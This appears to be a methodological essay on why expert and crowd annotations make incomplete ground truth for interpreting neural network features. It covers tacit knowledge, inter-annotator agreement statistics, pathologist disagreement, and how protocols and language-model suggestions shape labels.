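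The categories that people learn can affect which differences they can see. In *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, volunteers learned to classify ten kinds of owl and ten kinds of wading bird. They learned one group by species and the other only as "owl" or "wading bird", with the same number of learning trials for each. Afterwards, they were better at telling new species apart when the birds belonged to the group they had learned by species. The improvement came from having to distinguish the species, not just from looking at the birds. Annotators who have spent years sorting images into a few broad classes may similarly have trouble seeing the finer distinctions that a feature tracks.

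Experts can often supply a missing label when asked about something they saw but left out. The radiologists who opened the scans for feature I76 recognised the distended bowel at once, although the written reports had not consistently mentioned it. Getting a label is harder when the parts are familiar and only their combination matters. Pathologists recognise both tumour and fat, for example, but had little reason to label the places where the two touch until a network's predictions drew attention to them.

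### Knowledge that experts cannot report

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called this tacit knowledge. One of his examples was that people recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how.

Another standard example is chick sexing. Egg producers want to separate male and female chicks soon after they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Professionals examine a bump about the size of a pinhead inside the chick's rear opening, and sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that these professionals say they have no idea how they decide in many cases.

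Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in a set of photographs. When they compared the circled areas, they noticed that a bump there was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

They then tested whether this cue was enough. People with no experience judged 18 photographs, half of them showing males, and got 60.5% right. After about a minute with an instruction sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, they got 84% right. A second group took the test twice without instructions and did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals averaged 72% on the same photographs. After the instructions, the beginners also made much the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation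 between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

The beginners had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The photographs showed many rare and difficult types, and professionals can gently squeeze a live chick to see how the bump changes shape. They also spend years learning unusual cases that the simple rule does not cover. But the experiment shows that much of a skill can be easy to put into words even if the people who have it never have. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram like Biederman and Shiffrar's in their training.

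Chick sexing also shows which labels are missing when experts' knowledge is tacit. A chick sexer can label every bird "male" or "female", so the label set would include the bird's sex but not the shape of the bump. If a network had one feature for a convex bump and others for the rare types, each might match "male" only partially. The feature for the convex bump would have no label of its own until someone put the shape into words, as Biederman and Shiffrar did.

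Radiologists seem to respond to a signal in mammograms that nobody has yet described well. Wu and Wolfe report experiments by Karla Evans and colleagues, who showed radiologists mammograms for a quarter of a second to two seconds. The radiologists could tell normal from abnormal cases better than chance, but they did no better than guessing when asked to mark the most suspicious place. They still beat chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. In a later study, radiologists also beat chance with mammograms taken three years before any visible sign of cancer. Wu and Wolfe think that something about the texture of the tissue is abnormal.

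A network could plausibly learn the same signal. But a feature that tracked it would do badly in a test like Nakka's, which compares features with boxes that radiologists drew around what they saw. The healthy breast would have no box, and even in the affected breast, the feature might activate far from the tumour.

### Asking experts for their reasons

When experts are asked what they rely on, their answers may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices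 by thinking of plausible reasons, much as an outside observer would.

Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. If this also applies to experts, a radiologist who marks the part of an image that led to a diagnosis may partly be marking where evidence for that diagnosis usually appears.

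People can also give convincing reasons for a choice they didn't make. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites research in which people did this after the experimenter had secretly changed the outcome of their choice.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report what they are currently paying attention to, and that such reports are useful evidence if people make them while doing the task. Reports are much less reliable when people must explain their reasons or describe something they did some time ago. On this view, the shoppers did not report the position of the stockings because they had never paid attention to it and so had no memory of it. This explains the result well, but it also implies that a report will leave out any cause the person did not notice.

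For labelling, their argument is a reason to ask experts what they are looking at while they work, instead of asking them afterwards why they chose a label. But a chick sexer looks at each bird for about half a second, which leaves little to report, and talking can change the judgement. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists reported their search techniques aloud while reading chest X-rays, and missed fewer second abnormalities than usual. This may help if the goal is to get more complete labels, but not if the goal is to find out what radiologists normally rely on.

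### When expert judgement deserves trust

Experts can make reliable judgements that they cannot explain. Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust such intuitions. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying skilled decisions in real work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that the reliability of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

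James Shanteau had come to a similar conclusion in 1992. Experts such as livestock judges and weather forecasters tended to perform well, while those such as clinical psychologists and stockbrokers tended to perform poorly. Shanteau attributed this largely to the tasks, since people do better when a problem repeats and they find out whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under certain conditions.

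Chick sexing meets these conditions unusually well. Biederman and Shiffrar report that experts checked the trainees' birds, and that sexers settled disagreements by cutting the chick open to examine its sex organs. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid one cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer there broke even at 35 correct birds out of 36, or 97.2%.

Radiologists get less feedback than this. A biopsy may tell them whether a lump they reported was cancer, but they may never learn about something they overlooked, especially if it was harmless. They get no feedback on a pattern that nobody records.

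An expert who names a model's features usually doesn't find out whether the names are right. A typical annotator looks at the images that activate a feature most strongly, writes a description or chooses a label, and moves on to the next feature. The annotator's medical training still helps with features that track something medical. If all the images show calcification, a radiologist will probably see it, and has years of experience to support that judgement.

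A radiologist's judgement that a feature is noise is much less trustworthy than a judgement that it tracks something familiar, such as calcification, even if the radiologist is equally confident in both. To learn to identify noise well, a radiologist would need to see many features, some meaningful but unfamiliar and some random, and find out afterwards which were which. Hardly anyone has had this experience, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

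Researchers can partly avoid this lack of feedback. A feature responds to its input according to a fixed rule, so they can always check whether it fires on a new image. In *Explanations that Transfer*, medical experts read descriptions of features and predicted where they would fire. If researchers told annotators the right answer after each such prediction, the annotators could gradually learn which of their descriptions were too broad or too narrow. They still wouldn't learn whether the network uses the feature for anything.

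### What better annotators can fix

Many labels are missing because the annotators did not know enough. Each photograph in CUB, the bird collection that Klotz and colleagues used, got its labels from one crowd worker. An experienced birdwatcher would notice details that most crowd workers miss. Similarly, the radiologists in the gorilla experiment were better at finding nodules than a comparison group without medical training.

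Experts can also find much more when they are told what to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients who all had a particular kind of lesion. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading found the lesions in 39 patients (65%). Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (92.5%). If the readings were used as labels for whole patients, a perfect detector would get an F1 of 0.79 against the routine readings and 0.96 against the targeted ones. The readers were different people, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

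For a simple visual cue, instructions can partly replace experience, as they did for the beginners who learned to sex chicks from a single sheet. But someone has to identify the cue before they can write the instructions.

Experience seems to help less with things that nobody is looking for, though Hults and colleagues found mixed evidence. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers, but officers have good reason to look for guns. In the gorilla experiment, four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla and none of the 25 untrained people did, but these numbers are too small to show much. In the largest study, an online survey, 699 anaesthetists and trainees viewed a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head embedded in it. Only 34 reported it, and those with more than 15 years of experience did no better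 than those with less than five. More experienced annotators will probably add many missing labels for concepts they know, but there is little reason to expect them to notice a concept that is new to everyone.

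## What agreement between annotators shows

Researchers who publish a set of labels usually defend it by reporting how well the annotators agreed. Good agreement means other people with similar training would probably have produced much the same labels. It is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, and hardly any evidence that they are complete.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The plain percentage of agreement is misleading, because two annotators who guess will often agree by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for this, Cohen's kappa:

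κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of examples on which the two annotators agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the label as often as they did but applied it to random examples. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every example and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

The counts below come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), with "yes" and "no" swapped in the right-hand column. The annotators agree on 85 of 100 examples in both columns.

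| | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators mark it | 40 | 5 |
| Only annotator A marks it | 9 | 5 |
| Only annotator B marks it | 6 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 45 | 80 |
| Observed agreement, Po | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement, Pe | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

For the common label, A marks 49 of the 100 examples and B marks 46. By chance, they would both mark 0.49 × 0.46 of the examples and both skip 0.51 × 0.54, so they would agree on about 50%. For the rare label, A marks 10 and B marks 15, so by chance they would both skip 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%. The same 85% agreement is therefore much less impressive for the rare label.

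Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990. They also noticed that kappa can be higher when the annotators use a label at very different rates. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, one annotator applies the label to 60 of 100 items and the other to 70. They agree on 60 items, which gives a kappa of 0.13. If they still agree on 60 but the second annotator applies the label to only 30, kappa can rise to 0.26.

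The same thing can happen with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged from dogs' eyes whether the animals were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the eyes passed but the examiners still agreed on 53, kappa rose to 0.77. Researchers often translate kappa into words, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, but those words are not much use if the same rate of agreement can produce such different values.

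Some statisticians consider this a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that two annotators may both use one category most of the time because they correctly recognise that most cases belong to it, and kappa gives them no credit for this. That is a fair point about the annotators' skill. But someone who wants to match features to a rare label mainly needs to know whether the annotators picked the same cases. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting this separately, as positive agreement:

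positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of examples both annotators mark, and b and c are the numbers that each marks alone. Positive agreement is also the F1 that one annotator would get if the other's labels were the standard. It is 0.40 for the rare label in the table and 0.22 for the severely affected eyes in the dog study. As a label gets rarer, kappa approaches positive agreement, so a low kappa for a rare label usually means that the annotators mostly marked different cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another measure, the B-statistic, which is 0.82 for the rare label. Most of that comes from the 80 examples that neither annotator marked. The annotators agreed on five of the 20 examples that at least one of them marked.

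Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who have labelled the same examples. Klaus Krippendorff's alpha is more general:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing ratings, with small samples, and with ranks or measurements as well as categories. If radiologists rate something from 1 to 5, for example, alpha can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Like kappa, though, it only compares annotators with one another.

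### Reliability, validity and completeness

Shankar and Bangdiwala distinguish reliability, which is agreement between annotators, from validity, which is agreement with a gold standard. According to Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, gold standards are rarely available, and there is little point in labelling the data again when one is. Krippendorff therefore recommends measuring whether other people can replicate the labels. This is sensible advice, but replication doesn't show whether the labels are right or how many of the true cases the annotators marked.

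In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 images contain some concept. If two annotators mark only the same 10 conspicuous cases, they agree on every image, so kappa and alpha are both 1. Every mark is correct, but the annotators missed 90% of the cases, so a perfect detector scored against their labels would get an F1 of 0.18.

If a more thorough annotator replaces one of the two and marks the same 10 cases plus 50 of the others, the pair has found 60 of the 100 cases instead of 10, but kappa falls from 1 to 0.27. A project that required a kappa of, say, 0.6 would reject the better labels and might retrain the thorough annotator to mark cases more like the careless one.

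If annotators missed cases independently of each other, their agreement could be used to estimate how many cases are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose annotator A marks 50 true cases and annotator B marks 40, with 20 in common. B has found 40% of A's cases, and so presumably about 40% of all cases, which puts the total at about 100. But if both annotators mark only the same 10 conspicuous cases, the estimated total is 10 and the labels appear complete, even if both annotators missed many less conspicuous cases.

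### Why annotators miss the same things

Some cases are hard for everybody to see, and that alone makes annotators' omissions overlap. Radiologists also learn from similar teachers where to look and what is worth reporting, so two of them are likely to skip the same parts of a scan. Instructions have the same effect. The radiologists who labelled VinDr-Mammo drew no boxes around benign findings, so any two who followed this rule would agree perfectly on harmless calcifications by leaving them all out.

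*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes how 751 pathologists learned to score PD-L1, a protein on tumour cells that helps doctors choose a treatment. When they scored the same samples on two days, they gave the same answer 95.9% of the time at one cut-off and 91.4% at another. Doctors need this consistency when a treatment depends on the score. But the pathologists had learned to judge only PD-L1, so their consistency is no evidence about anything else in the tissue.

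Adding a third annotator with the same background won't help much with such omissions. Someone from another specialty might catch more of them, but would probably also make more ordinary mistakes and lower the kappa.

If a concept is on the annotators' list of labels but nobody ever marks it, observed agreement (Po) and chance agreement (Pe) are both 1, so the formula gives 0/0 and kappa is undefined. If the concept isn't on the list, there are no counts from which to calculate kappa. A study can therefore report a kappa above 0.9 for every label while a network relies on a concept that none of them covers.

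### How much experts disagree

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 US pathologists to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each, from one slide per biopsy. They compared the 6,900 diagnoses with those a panel of three leading specialists had agreed on after discussion. The pathologists matched the panel on 75.3% of diagnoses. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts. It was 48% for atypia, abnormal growth that is not cancer but raises the risk of it.

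Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of their biopsies, compared with 4% to 10% in practice. The ASCO Post reports that a later analysis, weighted to match the diagnoses of women in their fifties, put disagreement at about 8%. Someone who labels a large, ordinary collection of biopsies would therefore see high overall agreement and could easily overlook the poor agreement on atypia.

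The panel was also fallible. Its three members had all agreed on only 75% of the biopsies before they met, and Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. Pathologists disagree partly because tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and they have to divide that range into categories.

These figures give a rough baseline for interpretability scores. A feature that fires on exactly the slides the panel called atypia would have a precision of 0.48, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.58 when scored against the 115 pathologists' own labels. A feature that matched the panel just as exactly on invasive cancer would have an F1 of 0.92. An F1 of 0.58 could therefore be close to the best possible score for one label and a poor score for another, and it is hard to tell which without knowing how well people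 do on the same label.

Experts also disagree when they grade a cancer they have already diagnosed. In *Deep learning models for histologic grading of breast cancer* (Jaroensri, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2022), pathologists scored three properties of breast tumours from 1 to 3. The average kappa between pathologists, weighted so that larger disagreements counted more, was 0.56 for the number of dividing cells, 0.55 for how much of the tumour still formed tubes, and 0.36 for how abnormal the cell nuclei looked. For prostate cancer, *Low‐risk prostate lesions* cites a study of 23 specialists whose pairwise kappas ranged from 0.60 to 0.73.

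### Majority votes and adjudication

Most projects combine their annotators' answers into one label per example. The simplest way is a majority vote, which works well when each annotator is usually right. If three annotators each have an independent 0.9 chance of spotting an obvious case, at least two of them will spot it with a probability of 0.97. But if each has only a 0.3 chance of spotting a subtle case, the probability that at least two will spot it is 0.22. Majority voting therefore catches more of the obvious cases than a single annotator would, but fewer of the subtle ones.

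Accepting any annotator's mark would catch the subtle case with a probability of 0.66, but it would also keep every annotator's mistakes. If each annotator wrongly marks 5% of 900 images that lack the concept, this rule produces about 128 false labels, while a majority vote produces about seven. A majority vote is often better for training a diagnostic model, but it removes much of the evidence useful for checking whether a tool has found something people tend to miss.

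Jaroensri and colleagues used a vote of this kind to locate dividing cells. If their network identified a cell that only one of the three pathologists, or none, had marked, they counted it as a false positive. They note that the pathologists also disagreed about many of the cells on which the network appeared to be wrong.

Adjudication, in which experts discuss disputed cases or a senior colleague decides, can preserve a minority finding that a majority vote would discard. In one biopsy from Elmore's study, two of the three panel members initially missed a tiny area of invasive cancer. A majority vote would have recorded the biopsy as DCIS, but the panel discussed it and confirmed the invasion. In other biopsies, the panel considered an initial diagnosis of invasion and rejected it. The panel may well have been right, but a final label doesn't show whether the dissenter was persuaded or outnumbered.

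Experts can reach a consensus on regions, as they do on diagnoses. For *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, three pathologists each marked the parts of 240 slides that supported their diagnosis, then met to agree on a final set of 428 regions. A tool scored against that set gets no credit for finding a region that one pathologist marked but the group later dropped.

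Adjudicators normally see only the cases on which the annotators differed. A case that everyone missed counts as agreement, so it never reaches them.

Some researchers discard the disputed cases. Tsuneki, Abe and colleagues (2023), in *Inference of core needle biopsy whole slide images requiring definitive therapy*, wanted a network to separate slow-growing prostate cancers from aggressive ones. They excluded 310 of 1,321 cancer slides because two senior pathologists did not agree well enough about them. Most of these slides were close to the boundary between the two classes. The remaining labels are more reliable only because the hardest cases were removed.

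### Is disagreement information or error?

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against assuming that every example has one correct label. They thought disagreement between annotators often shows that an example is ambiguous or fits the categories badly, and that researchers should measure this disagreement instead of suppressing it. In 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for such disagreement and argued that it matters at every stage, from collecting data to evaluating models.

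Later medical studies support them to some extent. Tsuneki and colleagues' network assigned 114 of 645 test slides to both classes at once. The researchers gave ten pathologists 25 of these doubtful slides and 75 that the network had classified clearly. They measured agreement with the S-score, which also corrects for chance. It was 0.93 or higher for benign slides. For the doubtful slides it was only 0.18, and 0.26 when the pathologists repeated the exercise a month later. The network had not been trained on these ten pathologists' answers, yet it had picked out slides on which they would disagree. Jaroensri and colleagues' network tended to give intermediate scores to tumours on which the pathologists were split. If such disagreement came only from carelessness, a network could not predict it from the image.

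Predictable disagreement could still come from error. People disagree predictably about a blurred photograph too, and there may be a right answer that some of them get wrong. Annotators also get tired, click the wrong button and misread instructions. In one of the prostate biopsies, the network highlighted a patch of cancer that a pathologist had missed.

Having experts label the same examples again after a long break can show whether they disagree because they hold different views or because their own labels vary. If two experts hold different but stable views, each should agree with themselves much more often than they agree with each other. When 49 US pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart, they repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Different pathologists agreed with each other 43% of the time. Much of the disagreement about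 atypia therefore seems to come from pathologists who would give a different diagnosis on another day.

The ten prostate pathologists look far more consistent, with weighted kappas of 0.93 to 0.97 between their own two readings. But these figures cover all 100 slides, most of which were fairly clear. A pathologist who flipped a coin for the 25 doubtful slides and repeated every other answer would still score about 0.85 to 0.90. The pathologists did better than that, so they probably had somewhat stable views about the doubtful slides, though they may also have remembered some of them, since the readings were only a month apart.

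Relabelling can't expose a mistake that someone makes every time, so researchers need an outside measurement to find it. Jaroensri and colleagues compared the network's and pathologists' scores for dividing cells with the activity of a gene linked to cell division. The correlation was 0.47 for the network and 0.37 for the pathologists, which suggests that some of the disagreements between them were the pathologists' errors.

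For unfamiliar concepts, the most interesting annotator may be one who labels consistently but disagrees with everyone else. If one radiologist out of five keeps marking the same odd patches in scans they no longer remember, that radiologist probably either sees something the others can't or has a consistent bias. Both possibilities are worth investigating, but a majority vote would discard that radiologist's labels.

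### Language models as annotators

Many researchers have language models describe SAE features instead of people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, treat several models like a team of human annotators and use their agreement as a stand-in for the missing ground truth. They studied 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. Three other models, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, each wrote an explanation of every feature. A program then split the explanations into phrases and grouped phrases with similar meanings. The consensus score is:

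consensus = 1/3 × sum over groups of [(number of models in the group − 1)/2 × total weight of its phrases]

Each model's phrases have a total weight of 1. When each model produces one phrase, the score is 1 if all three match and 1/3 if only two do. A phrase that only one model produces adds nothing, so this score, like a majority vote, excludes anything that only one annotator identified.

Kim and colleagues recognise that the models may agree because they share biases, so they also test how well each explanation predicts where the feature fires. This test can catch a wrong explanation that all three models agree on, but it can't supply an explanation that none of them generated.

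In the case study, three interpretability researchers used the system to sort the features into five categories. Each spent about two hours labelling by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the remaining features. All three ended up with 45% to 51% of the features labelled "well-explained" and most of the rest labelled "noisy activation", meaning the examples have no coherent pattern. The kappas between the researchers ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, and the researchers differed mainly in how strict they were about these two categories.

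One DECODE researcher, with help from a language model, made reference labels for 233 features. Simple rules based on the automatic scores labelled only 10% of the noisy features in this set as noisy and 58% as well-explained. The three experts' results identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features. Combining the experts' results raised the average F1 over the five categories from about 0.4 to 0.62. Almost all of this gain came from replacing the classifier's guesses with more hand-made labels, and majority voting itself produced a net gain of only nine correct labels.

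The suggestions also influenced the judgement of one expert, who read the models' consensus before looking at the examples. For feature 10361, the consensus was "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation. The expert reversed the decision after a closer look showed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts formed their own interpretations from the examples first and showed no such effect. Three people are too few to measure how common this is, but Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend that annotators look at the examples before the suggestions.

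The "noisy" category is a bigger problem, because experts may also put unfamiliar concepts there. The experts put only 16, 20 and 25 features into this category by hand, and the classifier expanded each group to more than 7,000. One of its inputs was how well the language models agreed, so it was probably more likely to classify a feature as noisy if the models could not name it. Kim and colleagues suggest filtering out such features or retraining the SAE, but either could remove real concepts along with the noise.

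It is hard to say how closely language models' blind spots match people's. The models learned from text that people wrote, and they have to describe a feature in words, so a pattern that nobody has written about should be difficult for them too. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. But their blind spots are clearly not identical to ours. In 27 of the 233 features in the reference set, a person could see a pattern that the models' explanations had left out, such as a shared piece of spelling.

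DECODE can't reveal patterns that both the models and the experts missed. Researchers could look for these by giving people and models features whose firing rules are known, including some that are hard to spot. If each group failed on 30% of the features and their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about 9%. If both failed on close to 30%, they would mostly be missing the same things. Some overlap is likely just because some rules are harder than others, so the researchers would need to compare rules of similar difficulty, using a measure such as the number of examples a simple pattern-finding program needs to learn each rule.

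## How instructions and questions shape the labels

Labels also depend on the annotation protocol, which sets who labels, what they see, what question they answer, and how researchers combine the answers. A radiologist who ticks diseases on a list will produce different labels from one who writes on a blank page, even for the same scans. Changing the protocol can therefore change a tool's score even when the tool and the network stay the same.

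### Seven instructions for one task

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, ran an early controlled test of how much instructions affect annotations. They used 100 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and 100 multiple-choice questions that test common sense. Crowd workers saw each text with the correct answer and marked the words they thought important for that answer. Three workers annotated each text under each instruction.

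Many crowd workers did the task badly. Chiang and Lee first grouped them by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that employers had accepted. On the common-sense questions, about 17% of the annotations from workers with a rate above 80% marked no words, although the instructions said such work would be thrown out. For workers above 95%, the figure was 1.7%, but some still marked only the opening word or seemed to choose words at random. For the main experiment, Chiang and Lee picked reliable workers by hand.

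They compared seven instructions. Four were vague and asked for either "words" or "parts" that either "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. A more precise one, "word remove", asked for words whose removal would make the worker less confident of the answer. The other two used the "part, support" wording and added four worked examples, which marked only the few most telling words in "word guide" and whole phrases in "span guide".

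Chiang and Lee then scored five saliency methods against each set of marks. Occlusion hides a word and measures how much the network's output changes. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results. The three gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. For each text, the researchers took a method's highest-ranked words, as many as the workers had marked on average, and calculated Cohen's kappa with each of the three workers. They kept the highest of the three kappas and averaged over all the texts. These are the results for the film reviews:

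| Instruction | Words marked | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Smooth Gradient | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, support | 36% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Word, critical | 29% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Part, support | 32% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Part, critical | 38% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Word remove | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
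| Word guide | 36% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Span guide | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first under "word remove" (0.47) and third under "span guide" (0.34), though the network and its saliency scores are the same in both cases. Two researchers, one using each instruction, could therefore have recommended different methods.

The score for Integrated Gradients falls almost steadily as workers mark more words. This suggests that the method matches people's choices of the few most important words but matches the rest less well, and that the instructions mattered mainly because they changed how many words people marked. The "word remove" instruction is the closest to what Occlusion does, but Occlusion still reached only 0.34.

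Some of the differences may be due to chance. Chiang and Lee report no margins of error, and the top three methods are often within 0.03 of each other. Keeping the best of three kappas also helps a method most when the workers disagree, because the method can then match any of three different answers.

Most of the patterns did not hold for the common-sense questions. Gradient and Smooth Gradient scored highest under every instruction, from 0.55 to 0.61. Integrated Gradients never scored above 0.36, and its score showed no clear relation to the number of words marked. One possible reason is that the network answered only 48.5% of these questions correctly, so there may have been little good reasoning for a saliency map to find.

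The "word remove" instruction produced the shortest annotations on both datasets, and only 10% of the words workers marked were stop words such as "the". Worked examples guided workers less reliably. Workers who saw the sparse examples in "word guide" marked slightly more words than those given the same instruction without examples, and on the film reviews the examples did not increase agreement among workers.

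### Choices in the protocol

Chiang and Lee varied the wording and kept other choices fixed. For instance, every worker saw the correct answer and had to mark at least one word. The table lists seven such choices and the direction in which each probably pushes the labels.

| Choice | Probable effect on the labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed menu of concepts | More labels for listed concepts, none for others | Partly measured |
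| A required minimum of labels | Labels where the annotator sees nothing | Inferred |
| Showing the correct answer first | Evidence for that answer only | Inferred |
| Showing only a feature's strongest examples | Features look clearer, and descriptions become too narrow | Clarity measured, narrowness inferred |
| Showing a suggested label or description | Labels move towards the suggestion | Measured |
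| A time limit | Fewer subtle or unusual findings | Inferred |
| No "I see a pattern but cannot name it" option | Unfamiliar concepts end up under a familiar name or as noise | Inferred |

Giving annotators a list of labels can improve their work by reminding them what to look for, as instructions did for the neuroradiologists searching for brain lesions. But the list can also leave out better names, as Bau and colleagues' list did for many units in the lowest layer. Researchers could ask annotators for free descriptions first and show them the list afterwards, so that it reminds them without confining them.

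A required minimum makes it easy to catch workers who skip the task, which is presumably why Chiang and Lee used one. But in feature labelling, annotators who must name every feature will also name the random ones, since a determined person can find a theme in almost any ten images. The share of features with a name would then be 100% regardless of the tool's quality.

Showing workers the correct answer can make an accurate saliency map score badly when the network is wrong. Suppose a network calls a sarcastic review positive because it contains the word "masterpiece". Workers who know the review is negative will mark the words that reveal the sarcasm, and a saliency map that correctly highlights "masterpiece" will be scored as wrong. Even when the network is right, workers who know the answer may look for words that justify it and mark some they would not have relied on without it. Hiding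 the answer from half the workers would show how large this effect is.

The question raters are asked can also rule out unfamiliar concepts in advance. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, uses a five-point scale for plausibility, or how well an explanation matches the reasons people would give. The top mark is for highlights that "closely match what a human would select", so a rater who follows the instruction has to give a low mark to a cue that only the network uses.

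The effect of a time limit is harder to guess. Annotators in a hurry will probably report what they recognise at once and leave out anything that takes thought. But the radiologists who saw mammograms for two seconds or less could often sense an abnormality that they couldn't locate. A short limit might therefore preserve an overall impression that annotators would replace with something easier to explain if they looked for longer.

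The "cannot name it" option would be very easy to add. Without it, an annotator who senses a pattern has to choose between a familiar name that doesn't quite fit and a category such as DECODE's "noisy activation". Researchers would need to check these answers, because people also see patterns in noise. They could show the annotator ten new examples, using a coin toss to decide whether each should be one that activates the feature. Someone who is guessing will sort at least nine of the ten correctly only about 1% of the time. Among 1,000 random features, though, about 11 would still pass by luck, so researchers should retest any feature that passes.

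### What suggestions do to labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of suggestions in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID vaccines and community resources. They could apply any of 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three of five workers chose it. Some workers also saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

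The researchers then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 was 0.47 against workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score for Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. GPT-4's answers were identical in both comparisons, so its improvement came entirely from the change in the workers' labels. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

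Suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Workers without help found four quotes in which someone based their decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. The assisted workers were no faster, but they felt more confident. Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving everyone the same suggestions raises agreement between annotators, so kappa can rise because the annotators are no longer independent.

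Experts may also be swayed by suggested labels, though perhaps less than crowd workers. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) describes a very small study in which four policy experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India. In one part, each expert labelled one interview without help and another with GPT-4's labels in view, using a fixed list of 20 topics. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, averaged 0.44 without its labels and 0.72 with them. They also worked more than twice as fast with the labels.

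In another part, the experts drew up the list of topics themselves. Two started from 22 topics that GPT-4 had proposed, and mostly merged or deleted these instead of adding their own. They ended with 12 topics, while the two who started from nothing ended with 27. The four then agreed on a joint list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed completely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it came up in only about 6% of the material. With only two people in each group, individual differences could explain much of the gap between 12 and 27. But the result is worrying for anyone who hopes experts will add what a model's description leaves out.

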